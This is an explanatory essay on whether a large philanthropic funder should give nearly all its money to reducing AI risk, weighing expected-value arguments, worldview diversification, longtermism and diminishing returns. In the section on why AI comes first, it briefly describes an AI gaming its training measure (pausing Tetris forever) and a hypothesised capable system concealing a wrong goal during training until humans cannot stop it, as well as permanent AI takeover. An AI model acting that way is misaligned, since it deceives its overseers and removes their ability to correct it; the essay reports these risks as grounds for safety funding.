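# Should nearly all philanthropic money go to reducing AI risk? The expected-value argument and the replies to it

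## A large funder, its separate budgets and the objection to them

Cause prioritization means comparing whole fields of charitable work, such as malaria control, farm animal welfare or the safety of artificial intelligence, before choosing projects within them. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder and adviser that called itself Open Philanthropy until November 2025, has worked this way for over a decade and has published much of its reasoning. This makes it a useful case for examining whether a donor who wants to do as much good as possible should spread money over several causes or put nearly all of it into one.

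Coefficient Giving began as a partnership between GiveWell, which researches and recommends cost-effective programs in global health, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and Asana. It became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell 2017), and Good Ventures remains its main donor. According to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, Good Ventures has given away more than $5 billion and has no staff of its own. Coefficient Giving therefore investigates and recommends the grants, while the donors make the final decision on how much each area receives. Tuna and Moskovitz have committed to spending the vast majority of their wealth within their lifetimes (Coefficient Giving 2025). The organization changed its name as part of a plan to work for many donors, and its former programs are now funds that outsiders can join.

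### Expected value and the next dollar

Most projects that a funder considers might fail, so it needs a way to compare gambles. The usual tool is expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. In *How Should a Large Donor Prioritize Cause Areas*, Dickens (2016) compares a project that saves one life for certain with one that has a 10% chance of saving a thousand. The certain project turns out better nine times in ten, but the gamble has an expected value of 100 lives, so a donor who cares only about expected lives saved should choose it.

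A donor with a large budget also has to consider what the next dollar will do, because this marginal cost-effectiveness can be far lower than the average. Suppose each of the two projects costs $1 million, and a second million spent on the gamble raises its chance of success only from 10% to 10.05%. That second million saves half a life in expectation. The average across the $2 million is still about 50 expected lives saved per million, which looks excellent, but new money would now do more good in the certain project.

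In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger describes the rule that follows from this reasoning. If an extra dollar does more good in one area than in another, the funder should move money toward the better area until the difference disappears. Berger says the organization has historically applied this rule within causes and "sometimes across" them. The dispute is largely about how far to apply it across causes.

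### Worldviews and buckets

Some comparisons between causes depend on questions that more evidence will probably not settle. *Worldview Diversification* (2016), by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder who later ran the organization, illustrates this with hens. It compares GiveWell's estimate that its top charity could prevent the loss of a year of human life for about $100 with an estimate that corporate campaigns spared over 200 hens from cages per dollar. If each hen's life is 25% better for two years, the campaigns buy the equivalent of a hen-year for about a cent. A donor who values a hen-year as highly as a human year should conclude that the campaigns do 10,000 times as much good per dollar, while one who thinks that chickens do not suffer in any way that matters should conclude that they do none. There are positions in between, but few of them imply that the two uses of money do about equal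 good.

Karnofsky used the word "worldview" for what separates these donors, meaning a set of highly debatable beliefs that favors a certain kind of giving. Some of the beliefs are moral, some are factual, and some concern method, such as how far to trust a rough calculation about something nobody can observe. Under his policy of worldview diversification, the funder would put substantial money behind each worldview it found highly plausible.

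In 2018 Open Philanthropy tried to turn this policy into a budget. It named three main worldviews. One was longtermist. Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future matter most in many important decisions today, and this worldview judges a grant by how much it improves the odds of a good long-run outcome for civilization. In practice that points mainly to work on existential risk, the risk that humanity goes extinct or permanently loses most of its potential. (The funder's own category, global catastrophic risk, is wider, because it also takes in disasters from which humanity could recover.)

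The other two worldviews, human-centric and animal-inclusive, were near-termist. Under both, a grant's value depends mainly on the good it does within roughly the next fifty years, though the funder also considered a version that counts future generations up to a cap of 10 to 100 times the number of people alive today. The human-centric worldview gives animals no weight, while the animal-inclusive one gives most of the relevant fish, birds and mammals at least 1% of the weight of a human.

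The funder then contrasted two ways of dividing money among them. Under what it called the default approach, it would score every grant on a single metric, such as years of life improved per dollar, and fund the grants that scored highest. Doubts about values would be included in the score as probabilities. Someone who sees a 50% chance that chickens count 1% as much as people, and a 50% chance that they count for nothing, would give a chicken 0.5% of a person's weight. A grant that helps 300,000 chickens would then rank above a grant that helps 1,000 people by the same amount, but a grant that helps 100,000 chickens would rank below it.

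Under the diversifying approach, the funder first splits its capital into buckets, one for each worldview, and judges each bucket's grants by that worldview's standard. A grant only has to do better by that standard than the last dollar the same bucket would otherwise spend. A malaria grant therefore competes with other ways of helping people alive now, not with grants to reduce the risk of extinction.

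How much goes to AI risk then depends on the size of the buckets. The simplest rule is an equal split, which Open Philanthropy thought blunt and hard to justify in principle. It meant to adjust the shares for how confident it was that each worldview is right and how much value is at stake under each one. It also considered the bargains that the worldviews might strike if they were separate people with different goals. It had no formula for combining these considerations and expected to rely on staff judgment, with the donors making the final decision.

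It did publish rough expectations. Long-term causes would probably receive the largest allocation, at least 50% of all available capital. About 10% would go to "straightforward charity", which for the near future meant GiveWell's recommendations. The reasons for this allocation had as much to do with character and trust as with cost-effectiveness. Half of that 10% would be a fixed percentage of each year's giving, and the other half could be spent whenever it would do the most good. The funder also expected policy work and scientific research each to receive at least $50 million a year for five years or more, and farm animal welfare to receive a substantial but unspecified share.

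Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification*, the current statement of the policy, lists four slightly different worldviews: global health and wellbeing, global catastrophic risk, scientific and technological progress, and an animal-inclusive worldview. The organization now says that it generally divides resources by how credible or well supported it finds each worldview overall, without converting the worldviews to a shared metric.

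### Where the money goes now

Annual giving has grown. Berger reported a total of more than $750 million in *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* (2024). For 2025, his letter reports over $1 billion across all causes, including more than $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures.

Funding for AI has grown much faster than the total. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports AI commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, with 2026 on track to pass $1 billion. Commitments in August 2026 alone were $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. These figures cover technical AI safety, security and field-building, which includes training researchers and starting new organizations. The smaller figures in Berger's letter, $46 million for 2024 and $157 million for 2025, cover only the technical safety team. Biosecurity is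 counted separately, at $30 million in 2024, $65 million in 2025 and more than $150 million so far in 2026. Most of the AI money appears to come from the main donor, Good Ventures. Staff wrote in *AI Safety Is Extremely Bottlenecked on Grantmakers* that they expected to move about $1 billion of its money into AI work in 2026, with more coming from other funders.

Funding for global health has also grown sharply. In 2024 the organization directed $87 million to charities that GiveWell recommends, according to Open Philanthropy's *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (2025). It first set aside $175 million for 2026, then in July raised that to $1 billion, an increase it called a one-off surge in Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026). Four months later, Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s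 Recommendations for 2027–2028*, announced $1.5 billion more for GiveWell's core grantmaking in 2027 and $2 billion for malaria work across 2027 and 2028, bringing the three-year total to $4.5 billion. Payments lag well behind these commitments. By the end of November, the organization had funded 30 grants on GiveWell's recommendation in 2026, worth about $373 million.

These numbers don't clearly show whether the funder has kept to the shares it expected in 2018. AI and biosecurity together received $416 million in 2025, at most about 42% of that year's total, but other grants may also have served long-term goals. More importantly, the 2018 shares applied to all the capital that the donors will ever give, so a single year can differ from them and still fit the plan. The 10% for straightforward charity was also a minimum, and the funder would add money to reach it if its other buckets left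 the share lower.

The surge in health giving is mostly a decision about timing. Coefficient Giving's *We're Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) attributes it largely to an expectation that much more philanthropic money will arrive in the coming years. Good opportunities would then be harder to find, and charities need to start growing now to be able to absorb the money. The July announcement adds that advanced AI, if it goes well, might make the world so much richer that such giving is less needed in the future. Neither point implies that the funder now finds the case for reducing existential risk weaker. Still, its 2026 commitments to AI safety and to GiveWell's recommendations are about the same size, so it is far from giving nearly everything to AI safety.

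### The maximizing objection

The objection to this arrangement starts from the premise that a dollar spent on reducing existential risk does vastly more expected good than a dollar spent on anything else, because so much depends on whether humanity has a future. If so, a dollar budgeted for health or animal welfare does only a small fraction of the good it could have done. A funder that aims to help others as much as it can should keep moving money toward reducing existential risk until the next dollar there does no more good than it would elsewhere. If the initial gap is large enough, the funder will run out of money before it reaches that point, so nearly all of its budget should go to reducing existential risk. Most of that should go to reducing AI risk if AI is the largest and most neglected of the risks.

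Karnofsky had already made the general form of this argument in his 2016 essay, as the case against his own policy. If one worldview seems 10,000 times better than the others, he wrote, even a 1% to 10% chance that it is right implies that a donor can do much more good by focusing on it. He also rejected reducing risk as a reason to diversify. Investors diversify because heavy losses can ruin them, but a philanthropist who backs the wrong cause suffers nothing comparable to bankruptcy, and the funder aimed to be neutral about that kind of risk. In 2018 the funder saw a strong chance that using a single common metric would leave it effectively "all-in" on something very similar to the long-term worldview. On its current policy page, the organization accepts that by dividing its money it "will fail to maximize impact by any single standard".

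Both sides agree that the funder's separate budgets look wasteful from within the long-term worldview. But the funder denies that it must judge them only from that worldview, or that it can measure the waste on a scale that holders of every worldview would accept.

Michael Dickens, an outside critic, made a version of the objection in 2016. He complained about the funder's grants for criminal justice and land use reform in the United States, which he thought were much less effective in expectation than its grants for animal advocacy and global catastrophic risks. He concluded that a very large donor should concentrate on a small set of causes, or perhaps a single one, but he did not ask for everything to go to AI. He also said that he knew little about the funder's private reasoning and might be missing something. The funder's side replied that it was much less certain than Dickens was about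 its cost-effectiveness estimates, and about how to weigh help for animals against help for people.

Some of the facts behind that exchange have changed. Dickens put worldwide spending on AI safety research at less than $10 million a year and assumed that Open Philanthropy could give away about $200 million a year in total. He allowed that returns might fall as money came in, and guessed that at around $1 billion a year an extra dollar for AI safety would be "only" as useful as an extra dollar for biosecurity. Coefficient Giving alone is now committing about $1 billion a year to AI safety. A maximizer today would also have to object to $4.5 billion for global health, far more than the grants Dickens criticized.

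## The argument from astronomical stakes

For more than twenty years, philosophers have been building a case for the claim that the maximizing objection starts from, the great advantage of spending on existential risk. Applied to AI, the case needs five premises:

1. The future could contain vastly more lives than the present.
2. Those lives matter morally, and they matter no less for coming later.
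3. Money spent now can lower existential risk by more than a negligible amount.
4. Money lowers existential risk most cheaply when it goes to AI risk.
5. A donor should choose the option with the highest expected value.

If all five hold, the next dollar should go to reducing AI risk. But they aren't enough to show that nearly every dollar should, and that difference matters for a funder with billions to spend.

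The argument goes back to *Astronomical Waste*, a 2003 paper by Nick Bostrom, then a philosopher at Oxford. Bostrom pointed out that a very advanced civilization could sustain an immense number of happy people across the reachable universe, so each year of delay in developing the technology loses a great many possible lives. He concluded that a utilitarian, who wants the largest possible sum of wellbeing, should still care more about safety than about speed. If civilization could last a billion years after settling space, a year's delay loses about a billionth of what is at stake, while reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth as much as avoiding ten million years of delay.

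Nick Beckstead's 2013 thesis made a related case from somewhat broader assumptions. Its central claim, quoted in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* (Greaves and Tarsney, 2023), is that what matters most in expectation is doing what is best for the "general trajectory" of our descendants over millions, billions or trillions of years.

Greaves and MacAskill give the most exact version of the argument in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021). They claim that in the most important decisions people face today, "every option that is near-best overall is near-best for the far future" and "delivers much larger benefits in the far future than in the near future". The far future begins about a hundred years from now, and a benefit is any improvement on wasting the money. This claim is about which options are better, and they argue separately for a similar claim about what people ought to do. One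 of the decisions they have in mind is how a philanthropist should spend money that can go to any cause, which is roughly the decision Coefficient Giving faces.

To defend the thesis, Greaves and MacAskill need a benchmark for how much good money can do in the near future. They use insecticide-treated bednets, which they say save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. They acknowledge that something more speculative might do better. They also leave out work on factory farming to avoid comparing species, so the benchmark doesn't cover the best options under the funder's animal-inclusive worldview.

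### The size and moral weight of the future

The expected number of future lives is an average over possible futures, and a few enormous futures account for most of it. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the paper gives an example in which humanity has only a 0.1% chance of surviving for a billion years, until the Earth becomes uninhabitable, with ten billion lives in each century. That chance alone adds 100 trillion lives to the expected total, or more than 12,000 for every person alive today.

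Greaves and MacAskill reach 100 trillion lives differently, by supposing that humanity stays on Earth and lasts about as long as a typical mammal species. They call this their restricted estimate because it gives no weight to settling space or to conscious digital minds. Their low estimate is a billion billion lives (10¹⁸), and their main estimate is a trillion trillion (10²⁴). They regard even the main estimate as cautious. Someone who sees a 0.01% chance that humanity fills the Milky Way should expect at least 10³² lives. Pessimism about survival changes the total much less, since a 50% chance of having no future only halves it.

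The restricted estimate is the most useful for testing the argument, because the two larger ones depend heavily on small chances of enormous futures, which raise a separate problem. But it also assumes that if humanity survives this century, it will go on surviving. Ajeya Cotra, then a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy, discussed this assumption in a 2021 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Ajeya Cotra on worldview diversification and how big the future could be*. She said Open Philanthropy was not convinced that a long future on Earth would be enough to make existential risk the top priority, unless humanity later became much better at defending itself.

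The next premise is that these lives count. Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley write in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking* that how much something matters does not depend on when it happens. The argument needs this premise because if a donor discounts wellbeing by just 1% for each year into the future, an endless future with a constant population is worth only about as much as a hundred years of the present. According to Greaves and MacAskill, almost all moral philosophers reject this kind of discounting. Economists are more divided. In one survey of specialists on discounting, 38% agreed that the rate should be zero.

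A donor can reject discounting and still doubt that it is good to create additional happy people. On person-affecting views, extinction is terrible for the people who die in it, but people who never come to exist lose nothing. Most of the 100 trillion lives then drop out of the calculation.

The case for reducing AI risk has an unusual advantage here. Greaves and MacAskill describe catastrophes in which a superintelligent system, or a dictator who controls one, takes over permanently and builds a large civilization. Many beings would exist either way, so preventing the takeover would make future lives better without much changing their number, and many person-affecting views can count that as a benefit. How much this helps the argument depends on how many AI catastrophes would leave a large population behind, and on the moral status of digital minds, since that population might consist almost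 entirely of them.

### Buying down the risk

Most things people do today have no predictable effect in a thousand years. Greaves and MacAskill therefore look for conditions that tend to last once reached. Extinction is the clearest case, since humanity would almost certainly not evolve again. Rule by a superintelligent system that can copy itself and never ages might be another. If money can change the odds of the world entering such a condition, its effects will not fade as most effects do.

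Their best-measured example is asteroid detection. By 2012 NASA's Spaceguard Survey had spent $71 million and found more than 90% of the near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometer wide. Greaves and MacAskill assume that an impact by an asteroid ten kilometers wide would have a 1% chance of causing extinction, and that advance warning would cut this chance by a twentieth. With these assumptions, the survey saved the equivalent of 0.05 lives per $100 on the restricted estimate, twice as many as bednets save.

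They make similar estimates for money not yet spent. The table gives lives saved, or the equivalent, per $100.

| Use of the money | 10¹⁴ future lives | 10¹⁸ future lives | 10²⁴ future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bednets (near-future benefit only) | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 0.00003 | 0.3 | 300,000 |
| Strengthening health systems against pandemics | 0.02 | 200 | 200 million |
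| AI safety and policy | 100 | 1 million | 1 trillion |

On the main estimate, every other option beats bednets by a huge margin, but on the restricted estimate, only AI does. So for a donor unwilling to rely on space settlement or digital minds, the argument holds only if the AI estimate is roughly right.

Greaves and MacAskill add that a donor who finds no good project today can pay for research to find one, or invest the money until one appears. To reject the premise, a critic would have to think that no project available now or later would make a noticeable difference to the far future.

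### Why AI comes first

Greaves and MacAskill assume at least a 0.1% chance this century of an AI catastrophe as bad as extinction or worse, and they estimate that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would remove at least 1% of that risk. Multiplying the two figures gives a 0.001 percentage point reduction in existential risk, or $10 billion per basis point. If 100 trillion lives are at stake, the money does 4,000 times as much good as the same amount spent on bednets.

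Their figure for the risk was deliberately low, since they report that expert judgments tend to fall between 1% and 10%. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, a chapter written for *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), collect several estimates:

- The philosopher Toby Ord put existential risk from AI at 10% over the next century.
- Joseph Carlsmith, then at Open Philanthropy, put it at more than 10% before 2070.
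- The median machine learning researcher in a 2022 survey gave a 5% chance that AI causes human extinction or permanently and severely disempowers humanity.

Shulman and Thornley say their own estimate is closer to Ord's. The numbers they collect date from 2020 to 2022, before most of the recent advances in AI, but their own view appears in the 2025 text.

The case for taking such numbers seriously starts with how developers train AI systems, which is by rewarding outputs that score well on some measure. Systems often score well in ways nobody intended. Shulman and Thornley cite a program that paused a game of Tetris forever to avoid losing. They argue that a far more capable system with the wrong goal would have reason to perform well in training and conceal that goal until people could no longer stop it. Competition between companies and between countries could also make developers less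 careful than they should be.

It is much harder to say how far money lowers the risk. If the risk is 10% and $1 billion removes a hundredth of it, lowering the risk by a basis point costs $100 million. That would save people alive today for about $125 each, so AI safety work would save lives more cheaply than bednets even if future lives counted for nothing. But a high risk may be high partly because it is hard to reduce, in which case $1 billion would remove a smaller share of it. Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that there is no hard quantitative evidence on how cost-effective AI safety work is. Their estimate was also for the effect of $1 billion when the field was tiny. Coefficient Giving alone has committed more than that to AI since the start of 2024, so a donor now needs to know what the next billion would do.

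A similar uncertainty affects the claim that AI is the cheapest existential risk to reduce. In the table, AI work does 5,000 times as much good per dollar as pandemic work. Part of the gap arises because Greaves and MacAskill take an AI catastrophe to be about 22 times as likely as extinction from a pandemic, but most of it comes from the assumed costs. They suppose that removing 1% of the AI risk takes $1 billion, while removing 1% of the pandemic risk takes $250 billion. The $250 billion is a deliberately conservative figure for strengthening health systems in general, and biosecurity work aimed at the worst pandemics would presumably be cheaper. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that AI safety does much more good per dollar than targeted biosecurity.

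The argument can also fail to favor AI safety over bednets if the estimates are low enough. Suppose there are 100 trillion lives to come, the chance of an AI catastrophe is 0.001%, and $1 billion removes only 0.001% of that risk. Then $100 saves a thousandth of a life on average, well below what it would save if spent on bednets. Greaves and MacAskill consider this combination unreasonable. They also have some sympathy with the complaint that there is little evidence to constrain such numbers, and they call the question contentious.

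The remaining premise is that a donor should use these estimates to maximize expected value. Greaves and MacAskill think that ordinary risk aversion would only strengthen their case, because the money buys protection against disaster. They are less sure that the argument holds under other ways of treating very small probabilities. Greaves and Tarsney point out that someone who finds the conclusion too demanding can also accept that one option is best but deny that anyone has a duty to choose it. That reply works less well for a funder whose stated aim is to help others as much as it can.

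### A worked example

Open Philanthropy wanted to know how much good its last dollar would do if all its money went to longtermist work. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that she had looked for one large project that could take a great deal of money without its returns falling much, and had settled on research to speed up the response to new pathogens. The money might pay for vaccines against whole families of viruses, rapid detection tools and stockpiles. The aim was to have the first doses of a vaccine or antiviral ready within a month or a few weeks of discovering a new virus.

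Cotra's estimate assumed that humanity would eventually develop this ability anyway, and that the money would bring it forward by several months or a year. If it arrived in 2040 instead of 2041, the benefit would be some fraction of one year's existential risk from pandemics. She estimated that billions of dollars would buy a small fraction of a "world saved", then scaled this up to about $200 trillion for a whole one. She meant the estimate to be conservative, and said the funder thought work on AI risk was more cost-effective at the time.

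At $200 trillion per world saved in expectation, reducing the risk by one basis point (0.01 percentage points) costs $20 billion. That is twice the cost implied by Greaves and MacAskill's cautious estimate for AI.

Suppose first that only people alive today count. There are about eight billion of them, so if an existential catastrophe would kill everyone, lowering its probability by one basis point saves 800,000 lives in expectation, at $25,000 each. Estimates for the best malaria charities at the time were around $4,000 to $5,000 per life. The pandemic research therefore costs five times as much per life saved as a malaria charity at $5,000.

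If future people count fully and outnumber people alive today by 10,000 to 1, slightly below the restricted estimate, the cost falls to $2.50 per life. The research is then about 2,000 times as cost-effective as the malaria charities.

Finally, a donor might have only 1% credence that future lives count in this way. Discounting those lives by that credence raises the cost to about $250 per life, which is still 20 times better than the malaria charities. The donor's credence would have to fall to about 0.04% before those charities were equally cost-effective.

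If reducing the risk by one basis point costs $20 billion, nearly all of the research's advantage over bednets comes from counting future people. A donor who gives them no weight should prefer bednets, but one who gives them even a little weight should prefer the research by a wide margin. The 1% calculation also puts both moral views on one scale, which the funder avoids by using separate buckets. Cotra favored combining this kind of reasoning with other ways of dividing the money.

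Reducing catastrophic risk can still be good value for people alive now when governments pay for it. Shulman and Thornley consider a ten-year package of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters, costing less than $400 billion. They expect it to lower the risk of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points. Valuing each life at about $7 million, the low end of the US Department of Transportation's range, they find that the American lives saved are worth $646 billion. A philanthropist has cheaper ways to save lives, such as bednets. On the same figures, the package costs up to $80,000 for each life it saves worldwide, or about $16,000 with the larger risk reduction that Shulman and Thornley think more likely. So the US government could have good reason to fund measures that a donor concerned only with people alive today would pass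 over.

### From the next dollar to nearly every dollar

The five premises concern where the next dollar does the most good. To recommend giving nearly everything to one cause, the argument needs a sixth premise. Even the last dollar of the donor's budget must do at least as much good there as it would elsewhere, given what everyone else is spending.

Greaves and Tarsney distinguish minimal longtermism from a much stronger view, expansive longtermism. Minimal longtermism holds that philanthropists, some policymakers and talented people choosing careers should direct significantly more resources toward existential risks from technologies such as AI, nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens, because of what is at stake in the far future. Expansive longtermism holds that there are many different ways to improve the far future greatly, and that in nearly every decision, the better options are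 better mainly because of their effects on the far future. It adds that this will probably remain true for decades, even if more than half of world GDP goes to improving the far future.

Greaves and Tarsney argue that the usual case for longtermism supports only the minimal version. That case rests on estimates of what a little more money would do now, which don't show how quickly the benefits would shrink as spending grew. If the world spent 2% of its GDP on well-chosen longtermist projects, another dollar might do more good if spent on near-term benefits.

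The best level of spending on existential risk depends heavily on how large its initial advantage is. In one of Greaves and Tarsney's illustrations, returns fall steadily as spending rises. If a dollar for existential risk now does ten times as much good as a dollar given to the world's poorest people, the best level is under 1% of world GDP. If it does 10,000 times as much good, the best level is about 71%. They have the impression that some longtermists believe the ratio is 10 or less and others that it is 10,000 or more, and they think reasonable people could hold either view.

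Because of high figures like 71%, Shulman and Thornley say the longtermist argument "overshoots" as a guide for governments. If losing all future generations is an overwhelming moral loss, a government should accept extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk. It might cut Social Security and medical care to pay for underground colonies whose residents never see the rest of the world. They conclude that no democracy could adopt such a policy and keep it. This is less of a problem for a private donor, who can give away a whole fortune without taxing anyone.

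Even minimal longtermism is compatible with the maximizing conclusion about a single funder. Greaves and Tarsney assume, for illustration, that the world spends about $1 billion a year on existential risk, or 0.001% of its GDP. Spending 2% would mean about $2 trillion a year. A modest shift for the world could therefore absorb many times any one foundation's money. Whether it would depends on how much useful work there is to fund, which the case for minimal longtermism doesn't settle.

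In some causes, extra money soon does much less good. By Greaves and MacAskill's figures, a dollar spent finding the remaining large asteroids does less than a thousandth as much good as a dollar spent on the original survey, which had already found most of them. AI safety work is nowhere near that complete, but it had much less funding when Greaves and MacAskill were writing. They noted that Open Philanthropy was the only major foundation with AI risk as a key focus, and that it spent less than $30 million a year on it. Coefficient Giving now commits more than thirty times as much. Greaves and MacAskill called neglect "crucial" to their argument, and were unsure whether strong longtermism would still be true if 10% of world GDP already went to the best long-term projects.

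Cotra produced her figure to find out whether the longtermist bucket could spend all the funder's money well. She told 80,000 Hours that giving a worldview more money is much less appealing if, by its own standard, the extra money achieves nothing. She chose pandemic research partly because biotechnology is expensive and already employs many people whom the funder could pay to do useful work, whereas the AI safety field was so small at the time that the funder wasn't sure it could find enough to support. If her estimate is roughly right, and pandemic research could absorb the whole fortune at that price, the last dollar spent on existential risk would still do far more good than a dollar spent on bednets, for anyone who gives future people even a little weight. That would support giving nearly everything to existential risk, but not to AI alone, because once the good AI grants ran out, the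 rest of the money would go to pandemics.

A donor who runs short of good grants can also wait. Cotra expected the best opportunities in AI to cluster in the five or ten years before AI becomes powerful enough to transform society. Cotra also thought that afterward the field might have so much money that the funder's own would matter less. A maximizer who shared that view might save money for those years, and would not move it to global health just because this year's good AI grants had run out.

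## What division of money maximizes expected value

The share of a budget that a donor should give to one cause to maximize expected value depends on how much better that cause is at a given level of spending and how quickly its returns fall as spending grows.

### Equalizing the last dollar

Suppose a funder spends $100 million on each of two causes, and another $1 million would do 300 units of good in the first cause and 100 in the second. Moving $1 million from the second to the first gains about 200 units. Each further transfer gains a little less, because it funds a weaker opportunity in the first cause and cuts a stronger one in the second. If, after $40 million has moved, another $1 million would do 180 units of good in either cause, the funder should stop there. The new split does about 4,000 more units of good than the original, since the 40 transfers gain an average of 100 units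 each.

Sometimes an extra dollar is still expected to do more good in the first cause even after that cause has received the second's whole budget. In that case, the second should get nothing.

Open Philanthropy (2022) used the same approximation when deciding how much to give to GiveWell's recommendations. It estimated that missing the ideal amount by $100 million would be only about as bad as wasting $5 million, which implies that the last dollars in the two uses would differ in value by about 10%. The waste becomes serious when the last dollars differ by a large factor, as supporters of the maximizing objection claim they do.

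The funder already accepts this reasoning within global health. Oehlsen (2024), in *Philanthropic cause prioritization*, imagines a grantmaker choosing between malaria in sub-Saharan Africa, which killed about 387,000 people under 20 in 2019, and childhood cancer in the United States. Cancer killed about 7,420 people under 20 in all high-income countries that year, and preventive malaria medicine costs $5 to $6.50 per child per year. The grantmaker should fund malaria work until another dollar spent on it would save no more children than a dollar spent on cancer. Oehlsen notes that no existing philanthropic organization is large enough to reach that point. A grantmaker who followed the rule would therefore give everything to malaria.

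In 2016 Karnofsky described a looser rule of thumb. The funder put money into each cause until returns seemed to be diminishing strongly, or until they were clearly worse than what the money could achieve elsewhere, whichever came first. The second condition is the equal-margins rule, but the first can stop funding sooner, because a dollar can do much less good than earlier dollars in the same cause and still do more than a dollar anywhere else. A maximizer would stop there only if the money it held back could do more good later.

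### From a returns curve to a split

To calculate each cause's share, a funder needs to know how fast returns fall. Karnofsky guessed that for causes such as farm animal welfare and AI risk, once spending had reached tens of millions of dollars a year, ten times as much money would accomplish only about twice as much good. If that pattern holds at every scale, the good done rises as spending to the power 0.301, because 10^0.301 is 2. The value of the next dollar is the slope of this curve, which is proportional to spending to the power −0.699, so each tenfold increase in spending cuts that value to a fifth.

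Now take two causes whose returns both follow this curve, and suppose that the first does *k* times as much good as the second at equal spending. If the budgets are *x*₁ and *x*₂, the last dollars are equally valuable when

*k* × *x*₁^(−0.699) = *x*₂^(−0.699).

Rearranging gives *x*₁/*x*₂ = *k*^(1/0.699), or about *k*^1.43. Because the power is greater than 1, a cause that is twice as good should get more than twice the money, about 2.7 times as much.

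Other curves give somewhat different shares. Under logarithmic returns, each doubling of spending adds the same amount of good, so the value of the next dollar halves with each doubling and the ideal budgets are proportional to *k*. According to *Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility*, Open Philanthropy has treated logarithmic returns as its default for grantmaking but has used a much flatter curve for GiveWell's recommendations. On that curve, doubling spending lowers the value of the next dollar by only about 23%. The table shows the share the better of two causes should get if both follow the same curve.

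| Advantage of the better cause at equal spending | Ten times the money does twice the good | Logarithmic returns | Flatter curve used for GiveWell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 73% | 67% | 86% |
| 10 times | 96% | 91% | 99.8% |
| 100 times | 99.9% | 99% | over 99.99% |
| Advantage that makes a 60/40 split ideal | 1.3 times | 1.5 times | 1.2 times |

On any of these curves, a 60/40 split maximizes expected value only if the two causes are almost equally good. If one cause is ten times better, it gets more than nine-tenths of the money. No cause gets exactly nothing, because the first dollar given to each is infinitely valuable on these curves. If one cause is 10,000 times better, the weaker one still gets about $1,900 of a $1 billion budget on Karnofsky's curve.

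Cotton-Barratt's *Areas of endeavour* gives a theoretical case for the logarithmic curve in fields such as research. Cotton-Barratt imagines a field whose problems vary enormously in difficulty, with about as many in each tenfold range of difficulty as in the next. If harder problems are no more valuable on average, each range takes about ten times as much work as the one before and yields about the same benefit. Returns are then roughly logarithmic, whether researchers choose the best problems first or work on everything at once. Cotton-Barratt warns that the approximation can fail near the beginning or end of a field, or when one discovery matters far more than the others. AI safety was near its beginning in 2016 and might depend heavily on a few discoveries, so the logarithmic curve is a weak guide to it.

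The shape of the curve also depends on how many second-best opportunities there are. With logarithmic returns, a funder that accepts grants half as cost-effective as before can spend twice as much. On Karnofsky's curve it can spend about 2.7 times as much, and on the GiveWell curve more than six times as much. Bednet programs are a good example of the slowly diminishing returns on the GiveWell curve. In Open Philanthropy's illustration, a bednet charity might achieve 1,100 units per dollar with its first $10 million and 1,000 with the next $10 million, because it can expand to a region with slightly less malaria. A charity researching malaria treatments might drop from 2,000 units per dollar to 500, because there are too few specialists to hire.

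Splitting money in proportion to each cause's estimated value is ideal under logarithmic returns, and it may also be a reasonable rule for a funder that doesn't trust its estimates. *Statistical foundations for worldview diversification* describes simulations in which this rule came closer on average to the ideal allocation than two more formal methods did, and presents the result as a foundation for diversifying. But even this rule gives 91% of the money to a cause that seems ten times as good as the only alternative.

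### Ten worldviews instead of two

Diversifying looks better when there are many good alternatives. Karnofsky imagined ten worldviews, one of them five times as good as each of the other nine. The footnotes Coefficient Giving published with the essay give the arithmetic. If a tenth of the budget does one unit of good in each of the nine ordinary worldviews, an even spread yields 5 units from the best worldview and 9 from the rest, or 14 in total. Putting the whole budget into the best worldview gives it ten times as much money but only doubles the good done there, to 10 units.

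The even spread beats going all in, but an uneven split does better than both. The best worldview should get ten times as much as each of the others, since 5^1.43 is about 10. That gives it 53% of the budget and leaves about 5% for each of the other nine. The total is then about 15.7 units.

Once the best worldview is more than nine times as good as the others, giving it all the money beats an even spread. If it is 100 times as good, its ideal share is about 99%, and giving it everything achieves more than 99% of the possible good. Karnofsky acknowledged that the argument for dividing the money holds only if the worldviews have reasonably similar expected value, and that an advantage of orders of magnitude would probably outweigh diminishing returns. Coefficient Giving makes the same concession in its current policy but denies that any worldview is so far ahead.

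A second footnote in the essay covers the case where the estimates are wrong. Suppose that one of the ten worldviews, and nobody knows which, is really worth 1,000 units at the standard budget, while another is worth nothing. An even spread always includes the exceptional one, so it yields at least 1,008 units. Backing the apparent best yields about 208 units on average, so in this case spreading the money does nearly five times as much good.

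The new assumption changes the expected values as well as adding uncertainty, so the example doesn't show that uncertainty by itself favors diversification. Every worldview now has a 10% chance of being worth 1,000 units. At the standard budget, each ordinary worldview is therefore worth about 101 units in expectation, and the apparent best is worth 104. Since they are almost equally good, the equal-margins rule already gives a nearly even split. A longtermist would object that existential risk is much more likely than the other causes to be the exceptional one. If so, uncertainty can strengthen the case for concentrating money on it. At equal spending, a 1% chance of being 10,000 times as good makes a cause at least 100 times as good in expectation, provided that the two kinds of good can be measured on the same scale.

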